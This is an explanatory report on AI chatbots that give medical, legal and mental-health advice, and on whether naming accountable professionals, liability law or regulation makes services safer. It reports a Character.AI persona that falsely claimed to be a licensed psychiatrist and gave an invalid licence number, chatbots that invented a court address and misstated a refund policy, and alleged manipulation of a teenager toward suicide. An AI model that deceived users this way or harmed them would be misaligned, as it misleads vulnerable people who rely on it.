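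Without a listener, there is also nobody to notice when something is wrong. Peart and colleagues worked with three mental health support workers to write nine scenarios in which a user mentions five signs of depression, psychosis or domestic abuse while asking for help with everyday tasks. In one version the user gave all five signs in a single message, and in the other scattered them across a long conversation. The support workers decided what a good response would be.

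GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3, DeepSeek V4 and Llama 4 Maverick met their standard in 26% to 59% of conversations when the signs appeared together, but in only 3% to 6% when they were scattered. Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 did much better, at 68% to 97% and 59% to 87%. The conversations were scripted, so the results don't show how often real users go unnoticed. But people who reveal these signs gradually are easy to miss, and they may be the most drawn to a nonhuman listener.

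### Legal advice without a lawyer

Legal trouble differs from a low mood because the user usually has to do something, such as file a form by a deadline. A professional adviser who gets it wrong may be liable. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (Owens, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) examines what people do when the adviser is a chatbot, using 153 first-person accounts of using AI for legal matters, posted on Reddit between January 2023 and January 2026. About 90% mentioned ChatGPT, and 77% described using AI to draft letters or documents such as court filings.

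Only 17.3% of the accounts mentioned an independent check, such as consulting a lawyer, looking up an official source or asking another model. Fifteen people asked several models, and one described making the models "argue with each other". Separately, 19.6% asked other Reddit users to assess the AI's advice while there was still time to change course. Even if nobody did both, more than 60% reported no check of either kind. People may check things without mentioning it, so the share reporting no check is an upper bound on unchecked use. Owens and colleagues also studied only people who chose to tell their story in public.

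Owens and colleagues argue that users act on the advice because it reads like a lawyer's and reassures them. That seems plausible, since people without legal training can't judge whether the advice is legally correct. A less worrying reason is that some users only needed a letter that would work on a landlord or an employer. One reported that a landlord waived a fee minutes after receiving a formal letter citing the law. Such a letter can work even if the chatbot is wrong about the law, provided the landlord doesn't know the law either.

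Relying on a chatbot in a legal dispute seems to work less well when the other side has a lawyer. Users reported a good outcome in 50% of disputes with an individual who had no lawyer, and in 25.8% when the individual had one. These are self-reports, and better-funded opponents may have had better cases. But the chatbot's mistakes could be serious. One user nearly failed to serve court papers on a defendant because the chatbot had invented the court's address.

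The users who asked Reddit consulted people, but not people who would be accountable for a mistake. Posts in forums about AI got an average of 38.4 replies, compared with 2.5 in legal forums. But only about 11% of the replies in the AI forums discussed the legal substance, compared with about 66% in the legal forums. Someone hoping for a second opinion could easily mistake a large number of replies for careful review.

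Lack of an alternative probably matters more in legal matters than in medicine. Owens and colleagues cite an estimate by the Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States, that low-income Americans get no help or too little with 92% of their civil legal problems. For a tenant who can't afford a lawyer, ChatGPT may often be better than nothing.

### Advice in four voices

A user may also trust a person who only appears to be behind the software. Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain (2026) tested this in *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* with 61 ASHAs, the village health workers ASHABot served in Rajasthan. None had used a chatbot based on a language model before. They looked at mock-ups of four WhatsApp chatbots that gave the same advice in different voices.

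A neutral chatbot, asked when to give the tuberculosis (BCG) vaccine, said at birth, or up to one year of age if missed. A second attributed the same advice to 84% of ASHAs in the area. A third, in a friendly voice, passed on what "Radhika, an ASHA in your area" had said. The fourth cited Health Department guidelines and displayed the department's emblem. All the voices were invented. Radhika did not exist, and the department had not written any of the answers.

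Each ASHA first compared the chatbots in pairs and chose the one she preferred. She then read four questions with answers, some of them wrong, and said whether she would follow each answer. Two questions had clear answers in the official rules. In the other two, the rules clashed with conditions in the villages, such as when a family refuses to let a woman give birth in a hospital.

| Voice | Times preferred, out of 61 | Right answers followed, clear cases | Wrong answers followed, clear cases | Right answers followed, hard cases | Wrong answers followed, hard cases |
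|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly fellow ASHA | 53 | 75% | 90% | 94% | 100% |
| What most ASHAs do | 36 | 87% | 57% | 71% | 80% |
| Neutral | 22 | 82% | 56% | 86% | 53% |
| Health Department | 11 | 90% | 9% | 89% | 7% |

In clear cases, the friendly voice had a calibration score of minus 15 points because the ASHAs followed its wrong answers more often than its right ones. The Health Department's voice scored 81. The ASHAs followed 18 of the friendly voice's 20 wrong answers in these cases and one of the department's 11. Counting the hard cases as well, they followed 34 of 36 and two of 25 wrong answers, respectively. With so few answers, the exact scores could easily be off, but a gap this large is unlikely to be luck.

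The ASHAs liked the friendly voice for the reasons that people like talking to machines. They wanted someone who was like them and would not report them. One had stopped asking about her mistakes after a supervisor scolded her in front of 15 colleagues. Another complained about the department's chatbot, "It felt like it was checking me instead of helping me." A third said she could ask the friendly one about menstruation and family planning without feeling judged.

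The friendly voice made the ASHAs less careful. One ASHA read that a child who misses the measles and rubella vaccine at nine months should not get it later, which is wrong. She had never heard of such a rule, but another ASHA had supposedly given the same advice, so she wondered whether it was an update she had missed. Wadhwa and colleagues point out that this need not be irrational. Relying on an experienced colleague is usually sensible, and her mistake was believing that the colleague existed.

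This result partly supports the psychological claim, since the ASHAs did respond to a person, or at least to the appearance of one. But it undermines the hope that people trust a person because she is really there to answer for what she says. A cue, such as a name or a warm tone, affects how people feel about the advice. The grounds for trusting the advice are whatever makes it likely to be right, such as a competent colleague who really gave it or a doctor who checked it. Wadhwa and colleagues changed the cue and kept the grounds the same, and the advice people followed changed dramatically. If trust is warranted, people should follow advice less when it gets worse, but with the friendly voice they didn't.

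The department's voice worked because it made the ASHAs stop and think, not because it deserved more trust than Radhika's. It was also invented, and it gave wrong answers under the department's name. One ASHA said that she already knew the answer, but the official style made her slow down and compare, and "That's how I saw the mistake." ASHAs have official training and had done the job for almost 15 years on average. A patient with no training has nothing to compare the answer with, and an official tone might make her follow everything, so this result doesn't show that services in general should speak like a government department.

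Even ASHAs do not always react this way. Some of ASHABot's users trusted it partly because the state health ministry was a partner. Wadhwa and colleagues changed the name, picture and wording together, so the stiff wording, rather than the department's authority, may have prompted the checking. The ASHAs also had no real patient and were only saying what they would do.

### The psychiatrist who did not exist

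A name invented for an experiment does little harm, particularly if the researchers explain the trick afterwards, as Wadhwa and colleagues did. But on Character.AI, where people talk to AI characters created by other users, some characters presented themselves as doctors. According to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When an AI Chatbot Calls Itself a Doctor* (2026), the service had more than 20 million monthly users and 18 million characters. One character, "Emilie", was described as "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient."

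On May 1, 2026, Pennsylvania sued the company behind the service. The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026) asks the state's Commonwealth Court to stop what it calls the unlawful practice of medicine. According to Michigan Public's (2026) account of the allegations, an investigator told the chatbot Emilie about feeling sad and empty, and Emilie mentioned depression and offered to book an assessment. Asked whether she could assess if medication might help, Emilie replied that this was "within my remit as a Doctor". She said she had attended medical school at Imperial College London and was licensed in Pennsylvania, and gave a licence number.

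The number was invalid. Pennsylvania's announcement of the suit, *Shapiro Administration Sues Character.AI*, adds that other characters claimed to be licensed medical professionals, including psychiatrists. The state wanted a preliminary injunction, a court order to stop the conduct while the case continues.

A licence number is a cue that normally comes with grounds for trust. A psychiatrist who gives hers has passed an exam and can be disciplined by a board, so she has something to lose if she is wrong. Emilie's number took no effort to produce and put nobody's career at risk. It might even be more persuasive than a doctor's name, because patients rarely ask a real psychiatrist for a number and would probably be impressed to get one. A suspicious user could have looked it up, but few people check their doctor's licence because they assume somebody else already has.

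Trust in Emilie as a psychiatrist could not be warranted, and neither could the trust Little Window's users placed in a person who wasn't there. Axios' *Shapiro sues AI chatbot over medical advice* (2026) reports more than 45,000 interactions with Emilie, but that figure doesn't show how many users took her for a real doctor. Character.AI is largely an entertainment service, and "You are her patient" reads like the opening of a role-play, so some users were presumably playing along. But someone who starts out playing may be unwell, and may stop treating the answers as fiction.

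It is also hard to say who is responsible for Emilie. A user created the character, a language model wrote her replies, and the company ran the service. Pennsylvania pursued the company under a decades-old medical licensing law rather than a newer AI statute, according to *No AI Law, No Problem*, a May commentary from the law firm Duane Morris. The court had not ruled on the allegations at that point.

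By October Character.AI had filed for bankruptcy protection. Law360's *AGs Say Character.AI Chats Must Be Protected In Ch. 11 Sale* reports that a group of state attorneys general told the bankruptcy judge in Delaware that the company should not sell its data until the court had addressed their concerns about privacy and protecting minors. In early December Character.AI announced that a buyer had won the platform at auction, subject to the court's approval. It said the sale would include user data, except for the accounts and data of users under 18. Adults who had told Emilie things they would never tell a doctor may have thought nobody was listening, but the company had kept their conversations and was now selling them.

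## Does making a named professional answerable improve a service?

A real psychiatrist, unlike Emilie, can lose her licence, and it seems natural to assume this makes her more careful. Governments and courts held doctors, pharmacists and bankers answerable for their work long before hospital websites had chatbots, so there is a record to check this assumption against. If the incentive works, services should be better where it is stronger.

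### A letter with a doctor's name in it

In April 2014 England's National Health Service began requiring general practices to give every patient aged 75 or over a "named accountable GP" (general practitioner, or family doctor). English patients register with a practice, where they may see any of several GPs. *Effect of Named, Accountable GPs on Continuity of Care* (Lloyd and Steventon, 2016) describes the terms. The named GP had to coordinate the patient's health and social care and provide continuity, meaning the patient would see the same doctor over time. The practice had to notify the patient, usually by letter, and make a reasonable effort to accommodate a preference for a particular doctor. Patients could still see any other GP in the practice.

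The government introduced the rule everywhere at once, so there were no practices without it to use as a comparison. Lloyd and Steventon planned to use the age limit instead, in a regression discontinuity design. Older people see doctors more often, but health doesn't usually change on a birthday, so people who have just turned 75 are much like people who are about to. Researchers fit one trend to patients below the limit and another to those above it, then look for a jump between the trends at 75. The named GP would be the most likely cause of such a jump.

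Barker, Lloyd and Steventon (2016), in *Effect of a national requirement to introduce named accountable general practitioners*, used the records of 255,469 patients aged 65 to 85 at 200 practices. They left out everyone aged 75 because the database held only years of birth, so they could not tell who had already had their 75th birthday. They measured continuity as the share of a patient's contacts that were with the GP the patient saw most, so a patient who had three of five contacts with the same GP would score 0.6.

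The share of patients with a named GP was 3.5% just below the age limit of 75 and 79.8% just above it, so the rule changed the status of about 76 in every 100 patients near the limit. To estimate the effect on those patients, researchers divide the jump in the outcome by the jump in the share with a named GP. For example, if continuity had jumped by 0.038 at age 75, the estimated effect of having a named GP would have been 0.038 divided by 0.763, or about 0.05.

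The estimate was 0.00, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.01 to 0.02. Even at the top of that range, having a named GP would have meant one more contact in fifty with the usual doctor. Barker and colleagues also found no significant change in how often patients contacted a GP or in referrals to specialists.

The Department of Health objected that nine months gave "limited time for the benefits" to appear, according to Pulse, a magazine for British GPs. By then the government had extended the right to a named GP to patients of all ages, from April 2015. Paul Cundy, a GP representative, called the scheme an "evidence based policy failure".

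A longer study has partly answered the reasonable objection about time. Tammes, Payne and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of a named GP scheme on continuity of care*, compared the two years before the rule with the two years after it in a sample of 27,500 patients at 139 practices. Continuity, measured on a different index that also runs from 0 to 1, fell from 0.434 to 0.403 among patients aged 75 and over and from 0.422 to 0.397 among younger patients. The difference between the two declines was small enough to be chance. Emergency hospital admissions rose in both groups, but more among the older patients.

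This study is weaker evidence than the first in some ways. Older patients were likely to get sicker faster whatever their GPs did, so the letters probably don't explain the extra admissions. The younger group also had a right to a named GP in the second year, so the comparison would understate any benefit. But if named GPs had helped everyone, continuity should have risen in both groups, or at least fallen more slowly than before, and there is little sign of either.

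The rule thoroughly covered identity, one of the four parts of accountability. By April 2016, practices had notified 97% of the older patients in the sample. The rule was much vaguer about the other three parts. The named GP was "accountable" for coordinating care, but Lloyd and Steventon mention nobody to whom the GP had to explain a patient's poor continuity of care, and no penalty if it stayed poor.

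The named GP also had little authority over which doctor a patient saw. When a patient rings the practice, his named GP may be fully booked or have the day off, so he may see whoever is free. Lloyd and Steventon note that three-quarters of people aged 75 and over already had a GP they preferred to see. Among adults of any age who had a preferred GP, 39% saw that doctor only some of the time or almost never. The rule didn't give older patients appointments with the doctors they preferred. Steventon, writing for the Health Foundation, the charity where he worked, suggested changing how receptionists behave, or dividing large practices into small teams of doctors who see each other's patients.

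Continuity itself does seem to matter. *Personal GP continuity improves healthcare outcomes in primary care populations*, a systematic review, covers 11 studies of hospital admissions with more than 13 million participants and concludes that seeing the same GP probably lowers the risk of admission by 10% to 15%. Some of that may be because people with settled lives and simpler illnesses find it easier to keep one doctor. Still, the contrast with the named GP scheme is large. That scheme is the closest precedent for a hospital that adds a surgeon's name to its chatbot's page without changing who reads the transcripts, and it suggests that patients should expect no improvement.

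### The threat of being sued

American malpractice law has much of what the GP scheme lacked. A patient who sues names the doctor, can make her explain a treatment she chose, and may win money from her or her insurer. According to *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?* (Courtemanche and Garuccio, 2026), 31% of American physicians have been sued at some point, though more than 70% of the suits end without a payment.

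If the threat of malpractice liability makes doctors more careful, patients should do better where that threat is greater. *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (Mello, Frakes and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 37 studies that compared the threat with how patients fared. The studies measured the threat using indicators such as insurance premiums, past payouts and state laws that limit damages.

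| Outcome | Studies | No link with liability risk | Some evidence of a link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Childbirth, such as birth injuries | 16 | 9 | 7 |
| Deaths, outside childbirth | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| Readmissions and avoidable admissions | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Other measures, such as patient satisfaction | 12 | 7 | 5 |

The rows add up to more than 37 because some studies measured several outcomes. Mello and colleagues could not combine the results into a single estimate because the study designs varied too much, and counting studies gives weak ones the same weight as strong ones. They conclude that greater liability, at least in its current form, was not associated with better care.

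*Malpractice Liability and Quality of Care* (2020), an editorial in the same issue of the journal, gives a reason for caution. Doctors tend to understand the law poorly and respond little to real differences in their liability. If a doctor in Ohio doesn't know that juries across the border award half as much, the difference can't affect how she works. Most of these studies compare more liability with less, so they can't show what would happen if patients were unable to sue at all.

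The US military comes close to providing that test. Active-duty personnel cannot sue over care from military doctors on a base, but they can sue over care at a civilian hospital. Their dependents and retired personnel can sue in both places. In *Defensive Medicine*, Frakes and Gruber (2019) used the dependents and retirees to estimate how care differs between the two settings for reasons unrelated to lawsuits, and attributed the remaining difference to immunity. They also studied closures of base hospitals, which moved many patients from doctors they could not sue to doctors they could.

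Immunity from lawsuits reduced spending on hospital inpatients by about 5%. NBER's *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018), a summary of the study, adds that patients who couldn't sue had 22% less diagnostic testing. Frakes and Gruber found no evidence that those patients did worse, though they don't regard the results as conclusive. Service members are healthier than most people, so a missed test may harm them less often. Military doctors whom patients can't sue are also still answerable to licensing bodies and commanding officers.

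The extra tests are an example of defensive medicine, in which doctors order unnecessary services, or avoid risky but necessary procedures, for fear of a lawsuit. Courtemanche and Garuccio reviewed more than 100 pieces of evidence on American laws that limit malpractice claims and found that caps on damages for pain and suffering generally reduce the amount of care without making patients worse off. The Kentucky Hospital Association paid for the review, and hospitals have an interest in that conclusion, but it agrees with what Mello and colleagues found. The evidence on testing was more mixed than Courtemanche and Garuccio had expected. Some studies found less testing after such reforms, some found more, and others found no change.

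By contrast, Frakes and Jena (2016), in *Does medical malpractice law improve health care quality*, found signs that care improved in states that changed the law to hold doctors to a higher clinical standard. They found no sign that it got worse when states capped damages. The standard the law sets for doctors may therefore matter more than the damages they face for falling short of it. A medical board that wants the surgeon to supervise his chatbot properly might do better to specify how often he must read its transcripts than to threaten him with a larger fine.

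### When having to explain helps

Psychologists have studied a narrower version of this question in the laboratory by telling people that they will have to justify their judgements to someone. Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed the research and examined when such accountability reduces bias, has no effect or makes bias worse. Tetlock later told Government Executive (2017), an American magazine for civil servants, that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement.

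Accountability helps only when people expect to answer to an audience they respect and whose views they don't know, and don't feel pressure to defend what they have already said or done. Didau, an education writer who draws on Lerner and Tetlock, adds that they need to know they will be answerable before they commit themselves.

These conditions make sense if people avoid mental effort when they can. A junior doctor who knows that her consultant likes scans can order one. If she has already sent the patient home, she can concentrate on justifying that decision. But if she doesn't know what her consultant favours and hasn't yet decided what to do, her best preparation is to look for holes in her own reasoning before somebody else finds them.

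A malpractice suit meets almost none of the conditions. It comes after the treatment, the doctor can guess what the patient's lawyer will say she should have done, and she is under great pressure to justify herself. The prospect of a suit could plausibly lead her to order more tests instead of thinking harder. The doctors who checked CataractBot's answers had a similar worry about their written record, and one of them described having to be "lawyer-like".

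The hospital could arrange something better for the surgeon. Each month, a physician he respects from another hospital could pick ten of the chatbot's conversations at random. He would have to write down what he thinks of each answer and why before learning her opinion, and he wouldn't know whether she finds the chatbot too cautious or too relaxed. He couldn't satisfy her by sending everyone to the emergency department, because she might be counting the needless trips.

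Even this might not help much. The suggestion makes him answer more for how he reached a judgement (process accountability) than for how the patient fared (outcome accountability). *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment* (2011) found that process accountability led to better judgements than outcome accountability only in simple tasks, where each clue adds a fixed amount to the answer. It had no advantage when the meaning of one clue depended on another, as when a leaking wound is harmless without a fever and alarming with one. In two separate experiments, reported in *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy nor strategy use*, people who had to justify their judgements were less confident but no more accurate in either kind of task.

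### The name on the pharmacy wall

Britain's pharmacies have had a named professional with set duties for years. *Responsible Pharmacist*, guidance from the General Pharmaceutical Council, the regulator for England, Scotland and Wales, explains that a pharmacy's owner must appoint a registered pharmacist to be in charge. The responsible pharmacist must secure the pharmacy's safe and effective running. The law also covers records, the pharmacy's procedures and the pharmacist's absences.

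Under *Part IV Pharmacies* of the Medicines Act 1968, a pharmacy must display a notice where customers can see it, giving the pharmacist's name and registration number and stating that he or she is in charge. According to Numark's *Responsible Pharmacist*, a guide for pharmacies, a pharmacy can have only one responsible pharmacist at a time, and nobody can be responsible for two pharmacies at once. The pharmacist remains responsible even while absent.

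All four parts of accountability are present. A customer can identify the pharmacist in charge, who can use the records to help explain what happened and has the power to stop a sale. The regulator can remove the pharmacist from the register. Emilie also displayed a number, but the pharmacist's number matches a real entry on a maintained list.

It is hard to say how much safer the responsible pharmacist rule makes pharmacies. It applies to every pharmacy that sells medicines, which leaves no similar pharmacies without one for comparison, and it has no age limit like the one Barker and colleagues used to make their comparison. The regulator is also still revising the rule. In December 2025 the General Pharmaceutical Council's *Consultation on draft rules and standards for responsible pharmacists* (2025) proposed new rules for the role.

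A named professional may also have less authority in practice than on paper. *Pharmacy compliance with RP regulations is mandatory not optional*, from the PDA, a pharmacists' union, reports a survey in which only 11.5% of respondents said they always had adequate rest at work. The union has an interest in complaints about working conditions, and tired people may be more likely to answer such surveys. But a pharmacist who is too exhausted to check a dose is a poor safeguard, even if they are clearly named and legally in charge of the pharmacy.

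### Bankers who answer to the regulator

After the financial crisis of 2008, few people in Britain believed that regulators were controlling bankers' conduct. In 2016 the government introduced the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which aims to hold individuals responsible as well as banks. HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) describes how it works. A firm must get a regulator's approval before it appoints someone to a senior management function, and a formal statement sets out that person's responsibilities. Regulators can act against a senior manager personally if the firm breaks the rules in her area and she did not take reasonable steps to prevent it. For less senior staff who could do serious harm, the firm itself must certify each year that they are fit for their jobs.

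The regime names executives mainly for the regulator's benefit. Few customers could say which executive answers for their bank's mortgage advice, and the regime doesn't depend on their knowing. It is a test of whether accountability improves conduct, but it provides no evidence about whether publishing a name makes customers trust a bank.

The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks and insurers, evaluated the regime after four years. Its *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020) used regulatory data, interviews, and surveys of firms and the regulator's own supervisors. About 95% of the firms surveyed said the regime was having a positive effect on individual behaviour.

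Reid objects in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR* that the 120 firms surveyed were less than 10% of the roughly 1,500 that the regime covered. If the regulator chose them fairly, 120 firms are enough to tell 95% from 50%. A more serious problem is that the firms were giving their opinion of the regime to the body that enforces it. Everyone Reid interviewed asked to remain anonymous because the subject was so sensitive, so firms may have softened their survey answers. The firms were also judging their own conduct, and the evaluation had no comparison group of banks outside the regime.

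The weakest part of the regime seems to have been the certification of staff below senior managers. The *Senior Managers and Certification Regime Banking Stocktake Report* from the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates how financial firms treat customers, found it unclear whether firms were using certification to judge how well managers managed. When the Treasury consulted on reforms in 2025, firms complained of thousands of individual assessments a year, and several said the certificate had become a formality. In April 2026 the government said it would remove certification from the legislation and let the regulators design a lighter replacement. It wants to halve the regime's burden while keeping individual accountability.

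After ten years, the government intends to keep the part that gives a few powerful people defined responsibilities and loosen the part that produces certificates for everybody else. This is weak evidence that the first part works, because governments often keep policies that don't work. But the experience resembles that of the named GPs, in that practices and banks both did the required clerical work and it is hard to find any benefit from it.

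Britain has no regulations specific to AI, so regulators have to apply the rules they already have, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. In January 2026 a committee of MPs told them this was not enough. The committee wanted the FCA to spell out by the end of the year what it expects of senior managers when AI harms customers, including how much assurance they need about the systems, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services*. In July the FCA's chair, Ashley Alder, defended the existing approach, calling reliance on the Senior Managers Regime and the Consumer Duty, a rule about treating customers well, "critical" to keeping pace, International Adviser's *FCA publishes roadmap on how to prepare for next phase* reports.

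In October the FCA published examples of good and poor practice in *AI in financial services* (2026). LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026), a summary by the law firm Latham & Watkins, says the examples should help firms apply the existing framework. But David Rundle, a partner at another law firm, argued in Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026) that they reveal little about what the regulator expects. In late November, Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) reported that the FCA had reminded firms using AI agents that their obligations remain with the business and its senior managers.

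A manager at a bank therefore knows that she will have to answer if an AI agent mistreats customers, but she is less sure whether she should read a sample of its decisions beforehand, commission an outside test, or refuse to use a model whose maker won't explain it. The "reasonable steps" standard protects her only if she can work out what those steps are. Until she can, her safest course may be to collect documents showing that she asked about the risks, which is the sort of defensiveness Lerner and Tetlock would predict.

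### Taking the blame for a machine

The regime would become unfair if the regulator punished managers for things they could not have prevented. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) named this problem after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the reputation of the automated system at the operator's expense.

Elish's main example is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve jammed open, and the cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge of the water level in the core, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, and over a third of the uranium core melted. The headlines blamed human error, although managers had known for weeks about trouble with the pipe whose blockage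 began the accident and had chosen not to shut the plant down.

The operators did turn off the pumps, and Elish does not claim they did nothing wrong. The complaint is that the headlines left out the people who designed the control room, cut costs in running the plant and failed to regulate it. Elish sees the same pattern in the crash of Air France Flight 447, which killed 228 people in 2009, and fears it will recur with self-driving cars. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while a safety driver sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. When Elish wrote, the driver was facing possible criminal charges.

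A steward can become a crumple zone by lacking authority or, less obviously, by lacking accurate information. If the NHS had fined named GPs for poor continuity, it would have been punishing them for appointments they didn't control. The operators at Three Mile Island had the authority to switch off the pumps, and used it, but they lacked accurate information. The surgeon could be in the same position, even with an off switch on his desk, if the model's maker can change the model without telling him or if he sees only the chatbot's own summaries of its conversations.

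The timing of the surgeon's review also matters. He promised to read the night's transcripts by eight in the morning, and the woman asked about her dressing at two, so he can't stop the chatbot from giving her a bad answer, however conscientious he is. It is fair to blame him if he skips the transcripts and nobody phones her, or if he knew that the chatbot handled leaking wounds badly and left it running. It is less fair to blame him for the six hours in between. Whoever decided to let patients act on unchecked answers overnight should be answerable for those hours, and that may be the hospital's management. If it was the surgeon, he should have considered the risk before he signed.

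The hospital could reduce the danger by writing down what the surgeon is responsible for, as British banks must for their senior managers, and by giving him access to the logs, enough time to do the job and the power to switch the system off. If it refuses, he can decline to be named. It is harder to pity a surgeon who accepts anyway, perhaps for the fee, than an operator who misread a gauge. His patients are worse off than he is, because they wrongly believe somebody is in charge.

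## Who answers in law when a chatbot does harm?

Suppose the woman's wound turns septic because the hospital's chatbot told her to go back to bed. She could try to sue the hospital, the company that made the model, or the surgeon whose name is on the page. She would probably start with the hospital, because the best-known legal claims over chatbots have been against companies. Some American states require a licensed individual for therapy. People can use chatbots for legal help that normally only a lawyer may sell, but they aren't owed the duties a lawyer would have.

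### The airline and its chatbot

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares for a flight to his grandmother's funeral. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the discount afterwards. The airline's policy, set out elsewhere on the same site, allowed no such refund, and the airline refused to pay. Moffatt took the dispute to the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims in British Columbia. The tribunal found that Air Canada owed its chatbot's users a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate (Thompson, 2024, *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*). It awarded him $650.88 in damages.

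Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal thought this amounted to treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". The passage appears in Daly (2024), *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, an exchange between legal scholars. If the argument had succeeded, Moffatt's claim would have been against the chatbot, which had no money to pay it.

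The decision does not bind other courts. Hedley (2024), in the post *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called it a "low-level decision" that analysed the problem rather superficially. Still, it is hard to imagine a higher court accepting Air Canada's argument, since companies have long been liable for what their staff and web pages tell customers.

Moffatt could see which company was responsible, and it had the authority to correct or remove its chatbot. The company also faced a consequence, though it was small and took him about fifteen months to obtain. But nobody had to explain to him why the chatbot got the policy wrong, or whether anyone had tested it. The woman with the infected wound could make a similar claim against her hospital, but she would have to prove that the bad advice caused the sepsis, whereas Moffatt mostly needed a screenshot and a receipt.

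### Lawsuits over deaths

In 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, the service where "Emilie" posed as a psychiatrist, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. She alleged that a manipulative chatbot had drawn him into a sexually exploitative relationship and reinforced his suicidal thoughts (Jones, 2026, *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*). She also sued the company's two founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google, which had rehired them.

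Character.AI argued that the chatbot's words were protected speech. In May 2025 the judge let most of the case go ahead anyway, and allowed Garcia to treat the app as a product where her claims concerned its design rather than the ideas in its conversations. This distinction matters for any legal claim about a chatbot because American law makes it fairly easy to sue the maker of a defective product and very hard to sue a publisher over the content of a book, and a chatbot resembles both.

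No jury applied the distinction to Garcia's case. In January 2026 the parties agreed to settle, and the court dismissed the suit but gave them 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The companies settled other families' suits at the same time. Fortune (2026) reported that the filings contained no admission of liability and that the companies did not disclose the terms. Jones dates the final settlement and dismissal of Garcia's case to October.

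The families may well have preferred a settlement to a trial, and it presumably got them money. But a settlement brings consequences with very little explanation. A trial could have made employees say under oath what they knew about the risks to teenagers and who decided to accept them. Garcia had named two individuals, but no court ruled on whether they were responsible.

OpenAI faces similar claims over ChatGPT. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16, sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in California. Seven more suits followed that November, four of them over deaths. OpenAI denied responsibility for Raine's death, arguing that he had misused ChatGPT in breach of its terms and that it had repeatedly directed him to sources of help. The Raines also sued ten employees under the placeholder "John Doe", because they could not know who inside the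 company had decided what. This is an example of Bovens's problem of many hands. The public can easily identify OpenAI and its chief executive, but identifying anyone else usually takes a lawsuit.

### When the company is gone

Liability only helps a victim if someone can pay. Character.AI filed on 12 October 2026 for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which lets a company keep running while a court supervises its reorganisation or sale. It had assets of $50 million to $100 million, according to Egypt Independent's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026), a republished CNN report. It owed more than $50 million and blamed high development costs, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. The chief executive also mentioned "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News's *Character.ai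 files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). So the lawsuits seem to have contributed to the collapse, but were probably not the only cause.

If a chatbot harms someone and the company responsible then goes bankrupt, that person usually becomes an unsecured creditor. Lenders with collateral and the lawyers running the case are paid first, and the unsecured creditors share what is left in proportion to what the company owes them. If $20 million is left to cover $80 million in unsecured claims, a family with a $4 million judgment would receive $1 million.

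The platform can carry on under a new owner. On 2 December Character.ai announced that Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC had won the auction for its app, brand and AI models with a bid of over $32 million. Disney won some of the company's legal claims and a licence to some of its intellectual property for $20 million. The judge has not yet approved either deal, and a hearing is due on 7 and 8 December, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026).

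The court's notice, reproduced in the company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), describes the plan as a sale "free and clear of all liens, claims, interests, and encumbrances", so the buyer gets the chatbots without the lawsuits. The contract the buyer signed in November goes further, according to *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026). It requires the court to find that the buyer has no liability for "any user interactions" before the sale closes, and it doesn't commit the buyer to any privacy or safety rules afterwards. The final terms may differ, because this version of the contract predates the auction, which raised the price from $10 million to more than $32 million.

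There is a decent reason for a "free and clear" sale, in which a court order protects the buyer from the seller's debts. Buyers would pay little for a company with an unknown number of lawsuits attached, and a higher price leaves more money for the people who already have claims. The sale does much less for a user who was harmed in November and only realises it next year, after the old company has handed out its money. She may still have a chance. The law firm Barclay Damon notes that creditors can sometimes pursue the buyer for the seller's debts anyway, and gives the example of mass injury claims by people who were unknown at the time.

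Garcia could also sue Google, another protection that most victims lack. A person harmed by a small therapy app with no rich partner can recover only from the developer's assets and whatever insurance it bought.

Users would also have struggled to find out who was taking over. Smirks and Pangs was formed on 13 November, one day before Character.AI picked it as the opening bidder, and Character.AI tried to keep its backer secret. Dupré (2026) reports in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* that the judge insisted on disclosure and that the backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm. Dupré also reports the state attorneys general's claim that Character.AI holds chats from more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them belonging to minors. Character.AI's announcement calls the buyer the platform's "next steward" and describes it as committed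 to the existing safety and privacy standards, but the buyer did not put that commitment in the contract.

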